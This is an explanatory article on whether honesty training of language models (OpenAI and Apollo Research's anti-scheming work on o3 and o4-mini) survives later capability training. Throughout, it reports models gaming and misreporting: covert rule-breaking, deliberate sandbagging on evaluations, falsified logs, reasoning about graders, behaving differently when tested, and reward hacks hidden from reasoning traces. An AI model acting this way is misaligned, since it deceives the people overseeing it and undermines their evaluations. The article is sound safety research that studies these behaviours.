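# How trained honesty reasoning holds up when a language model is later trained for capability

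## Training a model to reason about honesty, and the training that follows

A language model trained in honesty deliberation reasons about written rules against deception before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers teach this because a model that works on its own, with access to files, email and code, can succeed at a task by hiding things. It can report unfinished work as finished, or break a rule and leave that out of its summary. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment in which such training cut deceptive behaviour in two models about thirtyfold. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe the experiment. Those results are for models that had just finished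 their honesty training. Many models are then trained further, largely for skill in coding and mathematics, and it is not obvious how much of the honesty remains afterwards.

### The usual order of stages

A language model acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of web pages, papers and code. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training is everything after pretraining and its extensions.

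Most companies don't publish their full training methods, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an openly available family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, used runs of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team included example instructions and reasoning in that mixture to prepare the model for later stages. The model was then trained on long documents, followed by SFT, preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. The whole sequence took about 56 days, including roughly nine for post-training.

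Other developers arrange the later stages differently. According to Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then a large RL run, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally a second round of RL. As of 2026, the leading commercial models go through many such rounds, and some developers train specialist models separately before merging their skills into one model. Developers can put a stage that teaches honesty almost anywhere in such a sequence, and outsiders seldom know where it is.

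### What an outcome reward leaves out

Much of the RL in these recipes uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The definition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is short:

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the final answer, and the verifier is whatever checks the answer, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Capability RL is reinforcement learning of this general kind. It rewards success on tasks such as coding or mathematics and does not reward honesty as such.

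The formula has no term for the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, so a model can earn full reward for bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct answer may come from flawed logic or from errors that happen to cancel. They found that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious mistakes. A process reward, which scores the intermediate steps, gives closer supervision, but it takes more work to build, and a badly specified one is easier to game.

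A model can lose honesty in the same way as rigour. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) list honesty as one quality of a good response, alongside correctness, completeness and style. They give the example of a hard programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Trying to fool the grader has five times the expected reward, so training favours it.

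Developers who train with RL commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Lambert describes this as a way to stop the optimisation from going too far. The penalty protects all of the model's earlier habits, not just the honest ones.

### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason explicitly about a set of written rules, called a specification or spec, before it answers or acts. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024 for the company's o-series models, which write a reasoning trace before responding. The rules in their spec mostly concerned harmful requests, such as a user asking how to take payments that the police cannot trace.

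Earlier methods used written rules as well, but only to label training data. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains the difference, a model under one of those methods never received the rules and had to work them out from large numbers of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the text itself. It starts from a reasoning model whose training so far has covered helpfulness and no safety data, and proceeds as follows:

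1. Researchers place the relevant part of the spec in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The model responds to a range of prompts, and its reasoning traces cite and apply the rules. A grader model with access to the spec filters out poor examples.
2. Researchers delete the spec from the prompts and finetune the model on the remaining text. The traces still refer to rules that are no longer in view, so the model has to learn their content in order to reproduce the reasoning.
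3. The model then goes through RL, in which a grader with access to the spec scores its responses.

People don't have to write the example answers. Other groups have since built similar datasets of reasoning that cites rules, for use with openly available models, according to the review of earlier work in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026).

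OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training applies this method to deception. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, described the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). The researchers kept an example for SFT only if the model had both behaved well and reasoned from the spec. In the RL stage they scored only the model's actions, not its reasoning, because they worried that grading the reasoning would teach the model to write traces that score well. Hobbhahn conceded that the SFT stage already puts some of this pressure on the trace, since it trains the model to imitate selected reasoning.

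### The anti-scheming spec

The full spec runs to between half a page and a page. OpenAI's abridged version has five rules on scheming and four general principles, which come to this:

- AS1: Take no covert action and practise no strategic deception, directly or indirectly.
- AS2: Treat any instruction or pressure to break AS1 as a violation of a more basic policy, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity.
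- AS3: Report breaches of AS1, so that one deception does not lead to a cover-up.
- AS4: If it is unclear whether something breaks the first three rules, assume that it does.
- AS5: If there is no way to comply with all the rules, refuse and tell a human so.
- GP1: Volunteer reasoning, intentions and actions to the humans involved.
- GP2: Refer unclear questions about the core principles to humans instead of settling them alone.
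- GP3: Keep to the rules just as strictly in unfamiliar situations.
- GP4: Accept no justification for breaking AS1 to AS4, including the argument that the result will be good.

In an invented example, a company asks a model to complete a report on warehouse accidents by the evening. A rule forbids the model to open personnel files without a manager's approval. The report must include the number of working days lost to injury, which appears only in those files, and the manager is away. A model without anti-scheming training might open the files, fill in the number and not mention where it came from.

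After the training, the model's reasoning trace should be different. Using the files without disclosing it in the report would withhold information relevant to the task, which AS1 forbids. The deadline is the kind of pressure AS2 describes, and the thought that the number is harmless and nobody will mind falls under GP4. The model has no permitted way left to finish the report, so AS5 applies. It declines to complete the report and writes to its supervisor that the figure is missing and why.

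Each real training environment gave the model a task and a rule, and made the task practically impossible to complete without breaking the rule. On their own, such environments would reward a model that refused everything, so the researchers added near-copies in which an honest solution existed. In the lost-days example, a near-copy might include the number of lost days in a spreadsheet that the model was allowed to read. The right response in these near-copies was to finish the task.

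### The first results

The researchers applied this training to o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models OpenAI had already released to the public. They mainly measured covert action, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They used it as a proxy for scheming because, according to Hobbhahn, current models do not yet pursue coherent hidden goals across situations.

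The training covered one narrow type of covert action, secret rule-breaking. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these using different methods. They tested for behaviours including sabotage, misrepresentation of facts and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. No environment instructed the model to act covertly, but each made covert action useful for some goal. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Results usually get worse when tests differ this much from the training data, and Hobbhahn said the training had generalised somewhat better than he expected.

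These counts are conservative. About six staff spent several days reading the reasoning trace behind every flagged case, and kept only those in which the trace showed unambiguous intent to deceive. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double the figures. The procedure guards against mistaking confusion for deceit, but it misses cases where a model deceives without writing down its intention.

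Some of the remaining failures were serious. In some, the model never mentioned the spec. In others, it cited the rule against deception and deceived anyway. In a very few, it misquoted the spec or made up a principle that permitted the lie.

Deception fell less on a test closer to everyday use. An internal OpenAI evaluation uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, with prompts that might lead a model to claim, for example, that it had improved a user's code when it had not. Deception there fell by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with about 97% on the main tests. It is unclear from the public posts which of the two models these figures describe. OpenAI cautions that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

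One candidate is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model could score well on the 26 evaluations by learning not to deceive or by learning not to deceive when it appears to be tested for deception, but only the first lesson carries over to ordinary use. After anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3.

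Reasoning about being tested affects behaviour. According to figures in Hobbhahn's talk, covert action rose from 13% to 24% when the researchers removed mentions of a test from o3's reasoning traces and let the model continue. It fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted such a mention into traces without one.

Still, the evaluation awareness that models state in their reasoning is too rare to account for all of the improvement. In o3 it rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert action fell by 12.6. Even if every newly aware sample would otherwise have contained a covert action, more than four-fifths of the fall would need another explanation. In o4-mini, the same calculation leaves slightly less than half of the fall unexplained. Unstated awareness could account for some of the remainder. The difficulty persists in much newer models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that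 a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable, and asks readers to weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Why order matters

The original deliberative alignment procedure trained models on the rules after training them for helpfulness. Anti-scheming training also started from finished products. The rates of 0.4% and 0.3% were therefore measured on checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training) whose most recent training was for honesty.

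Developers can continue training a model after honesty training. Hobbhahn noted that companies may do safety training before or after their largest reinforcement learning (RL) runs, and that even a model whose safety training came last can change again if someone else trains it. OpenAI, for example, lets customers run RL on its models for their own purposes. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested honesty training followed by capability training on o4-mini. Apollo Research reports that covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after the capability training. This is a case of erosion, the partial return of behaviour that honesty training had reduced.

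The warehouse report shows how an outcome reward could have that effect. Suppose a capability RL environment sets the same task, and its verifier checks only that the table is complete and the numbers are right. An attempt that opens the forbidden files scores 1 and one that stops and writes to the supervisor scores 0, so each round of training makes opening the files a little more likely. If the spreadsheet is available, an honest attempt can also score 1, and the reward does not favor the covert route. If this account is right, the damage should depend heavily on the proportion of capability tasks in which a model can succeed only by breaking the rules. Developers do not publish that proportion. Hobbhahn suspects, without inside knowledge, that large RL runs contain many environments that reward cheating.

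## The direct test: capability training after anti-scheming training

The most direct evidence comes from the o4-mini experiment, in which capability training followed anti-scheming training. OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo Research led the evaluations. OpenAI's post omits this experiment, so the public account comes from Apollo Research's post, a talk by Hobbhahn and the authors' forum comments.

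Apollo Research gives coding as an example of the capability training. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn described a large amount of coding RL, with more than 100 times the compute of the anti-scheming training. He also reported how often the model cited the anti-scheming spec at each stage.

| Stage of o4-mini | Covert action rate | Samples citing the spec |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8.7% | 0% |
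| After anti-scheming training | 0.3% | 81.5% |
| After further capability training | 0.8% | 65.8% |

In the talk, Hobbhahn gave the starting rate as 8.9%, but it is 8.7% in both organisations' posts. The difference is too small to affect the calculations below.

### A small rise or a near-tripling

Capability training added half a percentage point to the covert action rate. Relative to the 0.3% just before it, that is an increase of about 2.7 times. Relative to the 8.4 points that anti-scheming training had removed, it is about 6%, so about 94% of the original reduction remained:

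$$\frac{8.7 - 0.8}{8.7 - 0.3} = \frac{7.9}{8.4} \approx 94\%$$

Both descriptions are true because they compare the same half-percentage-point increase with different baselines. In 100,000 samples, the released model would take about 8,700 covert actions. That number would fall to 300 after anti-scheming training, then rise to 800 after capability training. Covert actions would therefore nearly triple during capability training, but anti-scheming training would still prevent 7,900 of the 8,400 it prevented before.

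Rounding makes the ratio of the two rates much less certain than the share of the reduction that remained. A published 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and 0.8% could be anything from 0.75% to 0.85%. The rate could therefore have risen by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, while the share that remained stays between 93% and 95%.

The strict counting rule is less of a problem. If a looser count doubled every rate, as Hobbhahn guessed, neither the ratio nor the share would change. But the rule would matter if capability training had made the model less open about its intentions, because reviewers would then have missed more cases at the last checkpoint than at earlier ones.

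Describing the increase as a ratio or as a difference also changes what one would expect from further training. If each repetition of the same amount of capability training multiplied the covert action rate by 2.7, the rate would reach about 2.1% after one repetition and 5.7% after two, and would pass the original 8.7% during the third. If each repetition added half a point instead, reaching 8.7% would take almost sixteen repetitions. The rate might also have levelled off already. The public posts give only one measurement after capability training, which fits all three possibilities.

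Hobbhahn said the model resisted further training slightly better than he had expected. The factor of 100 in compute measures only how much processing the training used, so it may make the result look more impressive than it is. A very long run of tasks with honest solutions might do less damage than a much shorter run full of impossible ones.

### How the reasoning changed

Capability training reduced citation of the spec more than it reduced honest behaviour. The share of samples that cited the spec fell by 15.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the increase from anti-scheming training, while only about 6% of the reduction in covert action was lost.

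When the model did consider the rules, it sometimes gave them less weight. Apollo Research reports that it began to treat the principles "slightly more as suggestions than strict rules". Hobbhahn described traces in which the model observed that solving the task would require covert action, acknowledged that this was bad, and put the task first. In the warehouse example, such a model would recognise that using the personnel files without saying so breaks AS1, but decide that a finished report mattered more, a trade-off that AS5 and GP4 do not allow.

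A model that never mentions a rule may have stopped recalling it. More practice at recalling the spec would do little for a model that already cites the rule but overrides it and deceives, so developers might need different remedies for the two problems. The public posts do not include the number of additional covert actions that followed each pattern.

The published rates suggest that the model's honesty did not depend entirely on citing the spec. After anti-scheming training, 18.5% of samples did not cite it. Even if every covert action had occurred in those samples, their covert action rate would have been about 1.6% (0.3 divided by 18.5). After capability training, the same calculation gives at most 2.3%. The released model, which never cited the spec, had a rate of 8.7%. This comparison assumes that the citation and covert action rates cover the same samples. The model may also have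 skipped the spec mostly in samples that gave it little reason to deceive, which would lower their covert action rate. If neither problem is large, anti-scheming training also changed the model's behavior when it did not cite the spec, and the fall in citations overstates the loss of honesty.

### The sandbagging test with no goal

The average of 0.8% combines tests that moved by different amounts. One that moved a lot was Sandbagging QA (No Goal), which OpenAI describes in a later post about o3. In this test, the model knows it is being evaluated and answers questions that measure its ability. It learns that scoring above a certain threshold will have an unwelcome consequence, such as preventing its deployment. Nobody gives it a goal or a role to play.

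Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that the researchers use no-goal settings to study tendencies a model picked up in training. When a test supplies a goal, a sceptic can object that the model was only following instructions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, he described an o3 trace from the no-goal test in which the model planned to compute each product and then deliberately add them up wrongly.

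In the comments on Apollo Research's forum post, co-author Axel Højmark gave the results for o4-mini. After anti-scheming training, the model sandbagged in 0 of 600 samples. After the additional capability training, it sandbagged in 14 of 600 and did not cite the spec in any of those 14.

Fourteen in 600 is 2.3%, but counts this small leave some doubt about the underlying rates. The exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 0.6% before capability training and from 1.3% to 3.9% after it. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, all 14 cases would fall into one of the two batches about once in 9,000 times if capability training had made no difference (two-sided p ≈ 0.0001).

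This test drew attention because its result changed so much, but the largest of 26 changes can look significant by chance. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by 26, giving about 0.003, so selection is unlikely to explain the result. The calculation also assumes that the 600 samples are independent. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers ran a few prompts many times, and the public posts do not state how many distinct prompts there were.

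If each of the 26 evaluations counted equally towards the average, the 2.3-point increase in the sandbagging evaluation would add only 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the overall half-point increase. Most of the erosion must then have happened in other evaluations, for which the posts give no separate figures.

### Reward process sycophancy

Højmark's comment included a passage from an earlier draft of the paper that tried to explain the 14 cases. In many of them, the model reasoned about what the evaluation was for, how its answers would earn a good score, and what the evaluators wanted to see. The passage's term for this is reward process sycophancy. It goes further than evaluation awareness, because the model doesn't just recognise a test but tries to work out the grading criteria and changes its actions to satisfy them. The term overlaps with metagaming, OpenAI's later and broader name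 for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario.

A language model classified each transcript for reward process sycophancy. In the no-goal sandbagging test, the share of transcripts showing it rose by 12.17 percentage points after capability training, more than in any other test. The average rise across all environments was smaller but statistically significant.

Some of this reasoning was already present before capability training, in the model that had received only anti-scheming training. That model's answers to a survey designed to detect power-seeking looked safe, but it wrote that it should choose the options involving the least power because its answers would be scored and it wanted to pass.

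The authors attribute the sandbagging to the same habit combined with a mistake. They say the model tried to work out what the developers wanted, wrongly concluded that they wanted a low score, and gave wrong answers on purpose. The mistake is fairly easy to understand because the model reads that a high score will bring a penalty. Højmark interprets the result as a misguided attempt to please the evaluator, not as evidence that the model wanted to be deployed, which the test was built to detect.

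That explanation would make the 14 cases less sinister, but a developer who relied on the test would still underestimate the model's ability. The explanation would also mean that the model's honesty could depend on how well it guessed what an evaluator wanted.

Reward process sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the 12.17-point rise was measured on the same 600 samples, it equals 73 additional transcripts. Only 14 ended in sandbagging, so most of the new reasoning about grading did not lead the model to underperform. Some other factor must distinguish those 14, such as what the model guessed about the evaluators.

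A rival explanation is that the model does care about being deployed. Hobbhahn told The Cognitive Revolution that o3 sometimes reasoned that it could not be helpful or solve tasks unless it was deployed. OpenAI likewise found that sandbagging in the released o3 seemed at least partly motivated by the consequences for the model's deployment or abilities. Capability RL rewards solving tasks, so it could plausibly strengthen such a preference without the model misreading anything.

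OpenAI also has a reversed version of the test, in which a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Running it on o4-mini after capability training would show whether the sandbagging depended on the threat attached to a high score. It would not settle which explanation was right, because a goal of being deployed and a misreading of the threat as a hint about the desired score would each give the model a reason to underperform only in the original version. The public posts include no result for this checkpoint on the reversed test.

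Højmark said reward process sycophancy seemed to drive the behaviour but probably did not fully explain it. The authors left the analysis out of the final paper because they had not had time to validate it to the standard they wanted. The 12.17-point figure therefore deserves less confidence than the sandbagging counts. It also depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as reasoning about grading, and Højmark gives no error rate for that judgement.

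### Why this test moved so much

Højmark was replying to Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, who had asked why capability training had such a big effect on this test. Roger wondered whether the training data had included something about the model's identity. If it had, the additional training might have directly changed how the model thought about its own deployment, and the sandbagging would be weaker evidence of the effects of ordinary coding practice. Højmark's reply did not address that possibility.

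Roger also suggested that honesty learned under pressure, as in the anti-scheming environments, might carry over well to other tests with obvious pressure but less well to a test that supplies no goal. Further training would then damage it first where it was weakest. He doubted this explanation because he thought it would have predicted the paper's other results relatively poorly. The score of 0 in 600 on the no-goal test before capability training also counts against the explanation's simplest form, since the honesty training had carried over very well to that test. The explanation can be right only if later training can disturb some behaviour more easily than other behaviour that looked equally good at first.

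A related experiment gives a clue about which stage of training produced the honesty. The researchers trained a version of o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5, and then gave it anti-scheming training. Sabotage became much less common, though further attempts to provoke it still found some cases. When Roger asked which stage had reduced the sabotage most, Bronson Schoen, another of the authors, replied in the Apollo Research thread that it had fallen "almost entirely during SFT", with RL removing the last few percent.

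If the same holds for covert action in general, the model learned most of its honesty by imitating examples of good reasoning, before RL rewarded it for acting honestly. The later capability training used RL on a much larger scale. The small overall rise is some evidence that a habit learned from a limited set of examples does not have to give way quickly under such training.

The comparison has limits. The researchers used deliberative alignment both to put the sabotage goal into the model and to remove it, which Schoen called "a bit cheating". A goal from another source might be harder to remove. Schoen's figures also came from a particular version of the code and do not exactly match those in the paper. The last few percent may matter a great deal when the final rate is 0.3%. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that the team needed both SFT and RL. The public posts do not include results for a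 model that went through capability training after only the SFT stage, so it is unclear which stage makes the honesty last.

### What one model and one training sequence can show

The experiment shows that erosion can happen in a commercial reasoning model, and that a large amount of coding RL does not necessarily undo most of the honesty training. It cannot show how much erosion is typical. The intervals for the sandbagging test describe two checkpoints and do not cover the differences that might appear if OpenAI repeated the whole training sequence with another random starting point, other tasks or a larger model. The public posts do not state whether the researchers repeated the experiment, and they report no equivalent experiment with o3.

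The cause of the rise is uncertain too. A useful control would be a copy of o4-mini that received the capability training but no anti-scheming training. If its covert action rate also rose by half a point, capability training might make models slightly more deceptive whether or not they had been trained for honesty. If its rate stayed at 8.7%, the rise in the honesty-trained model would look more like the loss of something it had learned. Another control would replace the coding tasks with an equal amount of training that did not reward task success. That would help show whether outcome rewards cause the rise or any long stretch of further training would. The public posts do not state whether the researchers ran either control.

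Several other details would change how much weight the result can bear. The public posts do not state:

- the absolute amount of capability training, or how it compares with the RL that produced o4-mini in the first place. Hobbhahn gave only the ratio to the anti-scheming training, which may have been short.
- the full mixture of tasks, including how many rewarded cheating. Apollo Research and Hobbhahn mention coding, while Roger's question refers to instruction-following data.
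- whether the training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
- how much the model's coding improved. A run that taught it little might also have disturbed little.
- how many samples lie behind the 0.3% and 0.8%. About 1,700 independent samples per checkpoint would make the difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With more than 180 environments, that is fewer than ten samples in each.
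- the result on OpenAI's evaluation based on ChatGPT-like conversations, where anti-scheming training had worked less well to begin with.

Evaluation awareness could also hide some of the erosion. Apollo Research reports that in a separate experimental run with no safety training, capability RL raised the share of samples with stated evaluation awareness from 2.0% to 20.6%. If o4-mini changed in a similar way, it may have behaved better in the tests than it would have in ordinary use.

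The earlier o3 result, in which covert action nearly doubled once the researchers removed mentions of a test, allows a rough estimate of this effect. If a fifth of o4-mini's samples contained such mentions, and these had the same proportional effect, the measured 0.8% would rise to about 0.9% without them. But o3 had not received anti-scheming training in that experiment, and that training might have made o4-mini more responsive to signs of a test. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that the team wanted to check this but decided against it because the trained models misbehaved too rarely to give a reliable answer.

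## What changes in a model's reasoning during capability training

The rise in covert action in o4-mini could mean that capability RL eroded something the honesty training had taught, or that it added something new. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, provides evidence on what capability RL adds in another model, o3. It examines checkpoints from part of o3's capability RL, before the model's safety training. Because these checkpoints had no honesty training to lose, they cannot show erosion directly, but they do show which habits of reasoning this kind of training can produce by itself.

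### More reasoning about grading and oversight

Apollo Research reported that stated evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during this run, although the run contained no alignment environments. These figures are averages over alignment evaluations, which test for deception and other unwanted behaviour. The model had not simply begun to call everything a test, because it never wrote that it was in an alignment test during capability evaluations, which were internal sets of hard engineering tasks.

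Metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's move. A model metagames if it obeys a rule because a monitor might catch a violation, even if it doesn't think it is being tested or is wrong about the monitor. OpenAI adopted the broader term partly because some late traces were so elaborate that the researchers couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in training, in a test or in neither.

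In one test, Log Falsification, the model has to record values that exceed a required limit, and it can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily over training while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that metagaming did not increase just because the model did more reasoning of every kind.

The model seems to have become more inclined to bring up the subject of testing, without becoming much better at recognising tests. When the researchers asked it afterwards to tell real transcripts from evaluations, its accuracy had not improved significantly.

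In the no-goal sandbagging test, the model's remarks about being evaluated increased only in the standard version, where a high score blocks deployment and the model had something to gain by underperforming. The researchers tell the model that it is being evaluated in both the standard and reversed versions, so a general habit of remarking on tests should have increased these remarks in both. Capability RL appears to have made the model think harder about evaluation when doing well on the task conflicted with getting a good outcome, which is also when honesty matters most.

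The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing its internal activity towards patterns associated with evaluation or with deployment. The results were mixed. In some tests, pushing in either direction removed misaligned actions, which they took as a sign that this model does not use the distinction between evaluation and deployment.

The model's actions changed as well as its words, with later checkpoints more often searching their environment for a grader they assumed was there. OpenAI also reports increases in metagaming in RL runs more recent than o3's.

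### What did not get worse

More reasoning about reward did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In the power-seeking survey test, the model privately answers questions that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the model's upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The misaligned action is to change the copy. Over the training run, the model considered more and more ideas about what the environment rewarded and who might be watching, but its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change.

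Successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, also stayed very rare across the training environments. Reasoning about graders grew with little observed cheating to reinforce it, even though repeated success at cheating would be the most obvious way for a model to learn such reasoning. It may have grown because it also helps on honest tasks, for example when a model anticipates hidden tests and writes more careful code.

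Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it act like a villain in unrelated conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for such a malicious persona in the traces and found no sign of one. They also ran some of the tests that had revealed broad misalignment in another model trained on reward hacking, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning.

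These findings make it hard to argue that capability RL turned o3 into a generally deceptive model, but they are less reassuring about its honesty under pressure. The misaligned action rate in the survey test started high and stayed high, and OpenAI reports that in many alignment tests the rate rose or stayed similarly high. The low rate of reward hacking counts only observed successes, so it may partly reflect well-built environments, and the model could have become more willing to cheat without finding more opportunities to do so.

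### Hints about reward against direct instructions

A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, measures that readiness more directly. The researchers first thought the model was trying to work out whether it was in an alignment test. But it often identified such tests correctly, reasoned at length and chose the misaligned action anyway, so they built a minimal task in which it made no difference whether the scenario was real.

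The prompt contains a direct instruction and a hint that the grader rewards an odd number instead. The gaming rate is the share of samples in which the model outputs an odd number when the hint gives it a reason to. The researchers compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the production version of o3. The rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed more than the other two across paraphrases.

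Any model might treat such a conspicuous hint as part of its instructions, so the researchers tested the effect of renaming the field that held it. The model did not exploit the hint under names such as "cost" or "loss", but under "score" and "grade" it did so more often as training went on. By the end of capability RL, the model would even follow a hint written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, after decoding it entirely in its reasoning trace.

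Confusion about what the user wanted does not explain the behaviour either. When the researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, the late checkpoint still followed it in some samples. Warnings about audits had some effect, but the model sometimes gamed the task even when a check was almost certain. Stating plainly that people would review its reasoning did not eliminate the gaming, and the model often reasoned its way to the conclusion that no review would happen.

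Outputting an odd number harms nobody, so the gaming rate is weak evidence of how often the model would deceive someone when something was at stake. The researchers call the results tricky to interpret, and they treat the test as a measure of which reading of an ambiguous situation the model tends to adopt. The most useful finding is that this tendency changed between checkpoints.

In the comments, one critic argued that such open gaming is almost an honesty test. A model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for such a small gain, the critic said, so a model that does this is probably just pursuing reward in the current episode. One of the researchers replied that capability RL had put hardly any pressure on the model to look aligned, so it had no reason to treat gaming as a damaging admission. The researcher added that the model's reasoning was too convoluted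 to reveal its ultimate goals. Both agreed that the late checkpoint games the task, but they disagreed about what it would do with more at stake.

### From the late checkpoint to the released model

Production o3, which went through safety training after the late checkpoint, gamed the toy task less than that checkpoint did. A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tentatively suggested that capability RL creates a drive towards reward, that safety training undoes or masks it, and that further RL probably brings it back. One of the researchers shared that impression and considered it settled that safety training had not removed all of the drive, but thought the biggest open question was how much had been undone and how much masked.

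OpenAI's figures for individual tests show how uneven the change was.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| No-goal sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

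Metagaming barely fell in the impossible coding task, which tests whether a model will submit work and falsely claim to have finished it. In the sandbagging test, metagaming more than doubled and misaligned actions rose about sixfold.

That increase complicates the simple account that capability RL adds bad habits and safety training removes them. In o4-mini, sandbagging on the same test returned in 14 of 600 samples after capability training. In o3, most of the sandbagging appeared after the late capability checkpoint. The public posts do not list every stage between that checkpoint and the release, and those stages may have included more capability training, so the sixfold rise cannot be attributed to safety training alone.

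The table also shows that metagaming and misbehaviour can occur separately. At the late checkpoint, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of log falsification samples but metagamed in only 54.9%, so in at least 40% it took the action without detected metagaming. In the released model's sandbagging samples, at least 43% contained metagaming but no sandbagging. Removing metagaming would therefore not necessarily remove the deception, and metagaming does not prove that a model is about to deceive.

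OpenAI suggests that metagaming survives alignment training because a model that already reasons about grading can pass that training by working out what the new environments reward, without reasoning from the principles they are meant to teach. If it guesses wrong and loses reward, adjusting the guess may be easier than adopting a different motive. Honesty training faces this problem when it comes after capability RL, and erosion when it comes before. OpenAI mentions in a footnote that reasoning about the reward process also increased when it gave safety-trained models more capability training, but says it has not studied this in depth.

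Metagaming is much less common in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it appeared in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. The samples cover different models and count different units, so they don't show which product has more metagaming. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. Both rates are thousands of times lower than those on the alignment tests, but the tests deliberately create conflicts that most users never present to a model.

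### Gone, or only unwritten

Metagaming and the misaligned action both almost vanished in the log falsification test. OpenAI says the released model may behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its metagaming. The company was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations when it published the figures.

We can see a falsified log without reading the trace, so the improvement in this test is real under either explanation. We don't know whether the model would behave as well where it saw no sign of a grader. The usual way to find out is to delete mentions of a test from the trace and let the model continue, as the researchers did with o3, but this works only if the model writes such mentions.

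A model can stop mentioning a behaviour in its reasoning trace but continue to do it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a demonstration from the safety card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the traces, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while hacking-related language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

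If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were mentioned in the trace. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with only 80 mentioned. Anyone counting hacks from the traces would have reported a fall of about a tenth, when hacking had actually risen by a quarter.

The covert action rates for o4-mini have the same weakness, because reviewers counted a case only if the trace showed clear intent to deceive. Suppose that 11.2% of covert actions were silent, meaning the trace showed no such intent, both in the released model and after anti-scheming training, and that 36.4% were silent after capability training. The three rates would then be 9.8%, 0.34% and 1.26%. The rate would rise nearly fourfold during capability training, more than in the published results, but about 90% of the original reduction would remain. This assumption is pessimistic because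 it uses the effect of direct pressure on traces, and it is unclear from the public posts whether o4-mini's capability training applied any. Silent deception would have to be much more common than this for the finding that most of the honesty training survived to be wrong.

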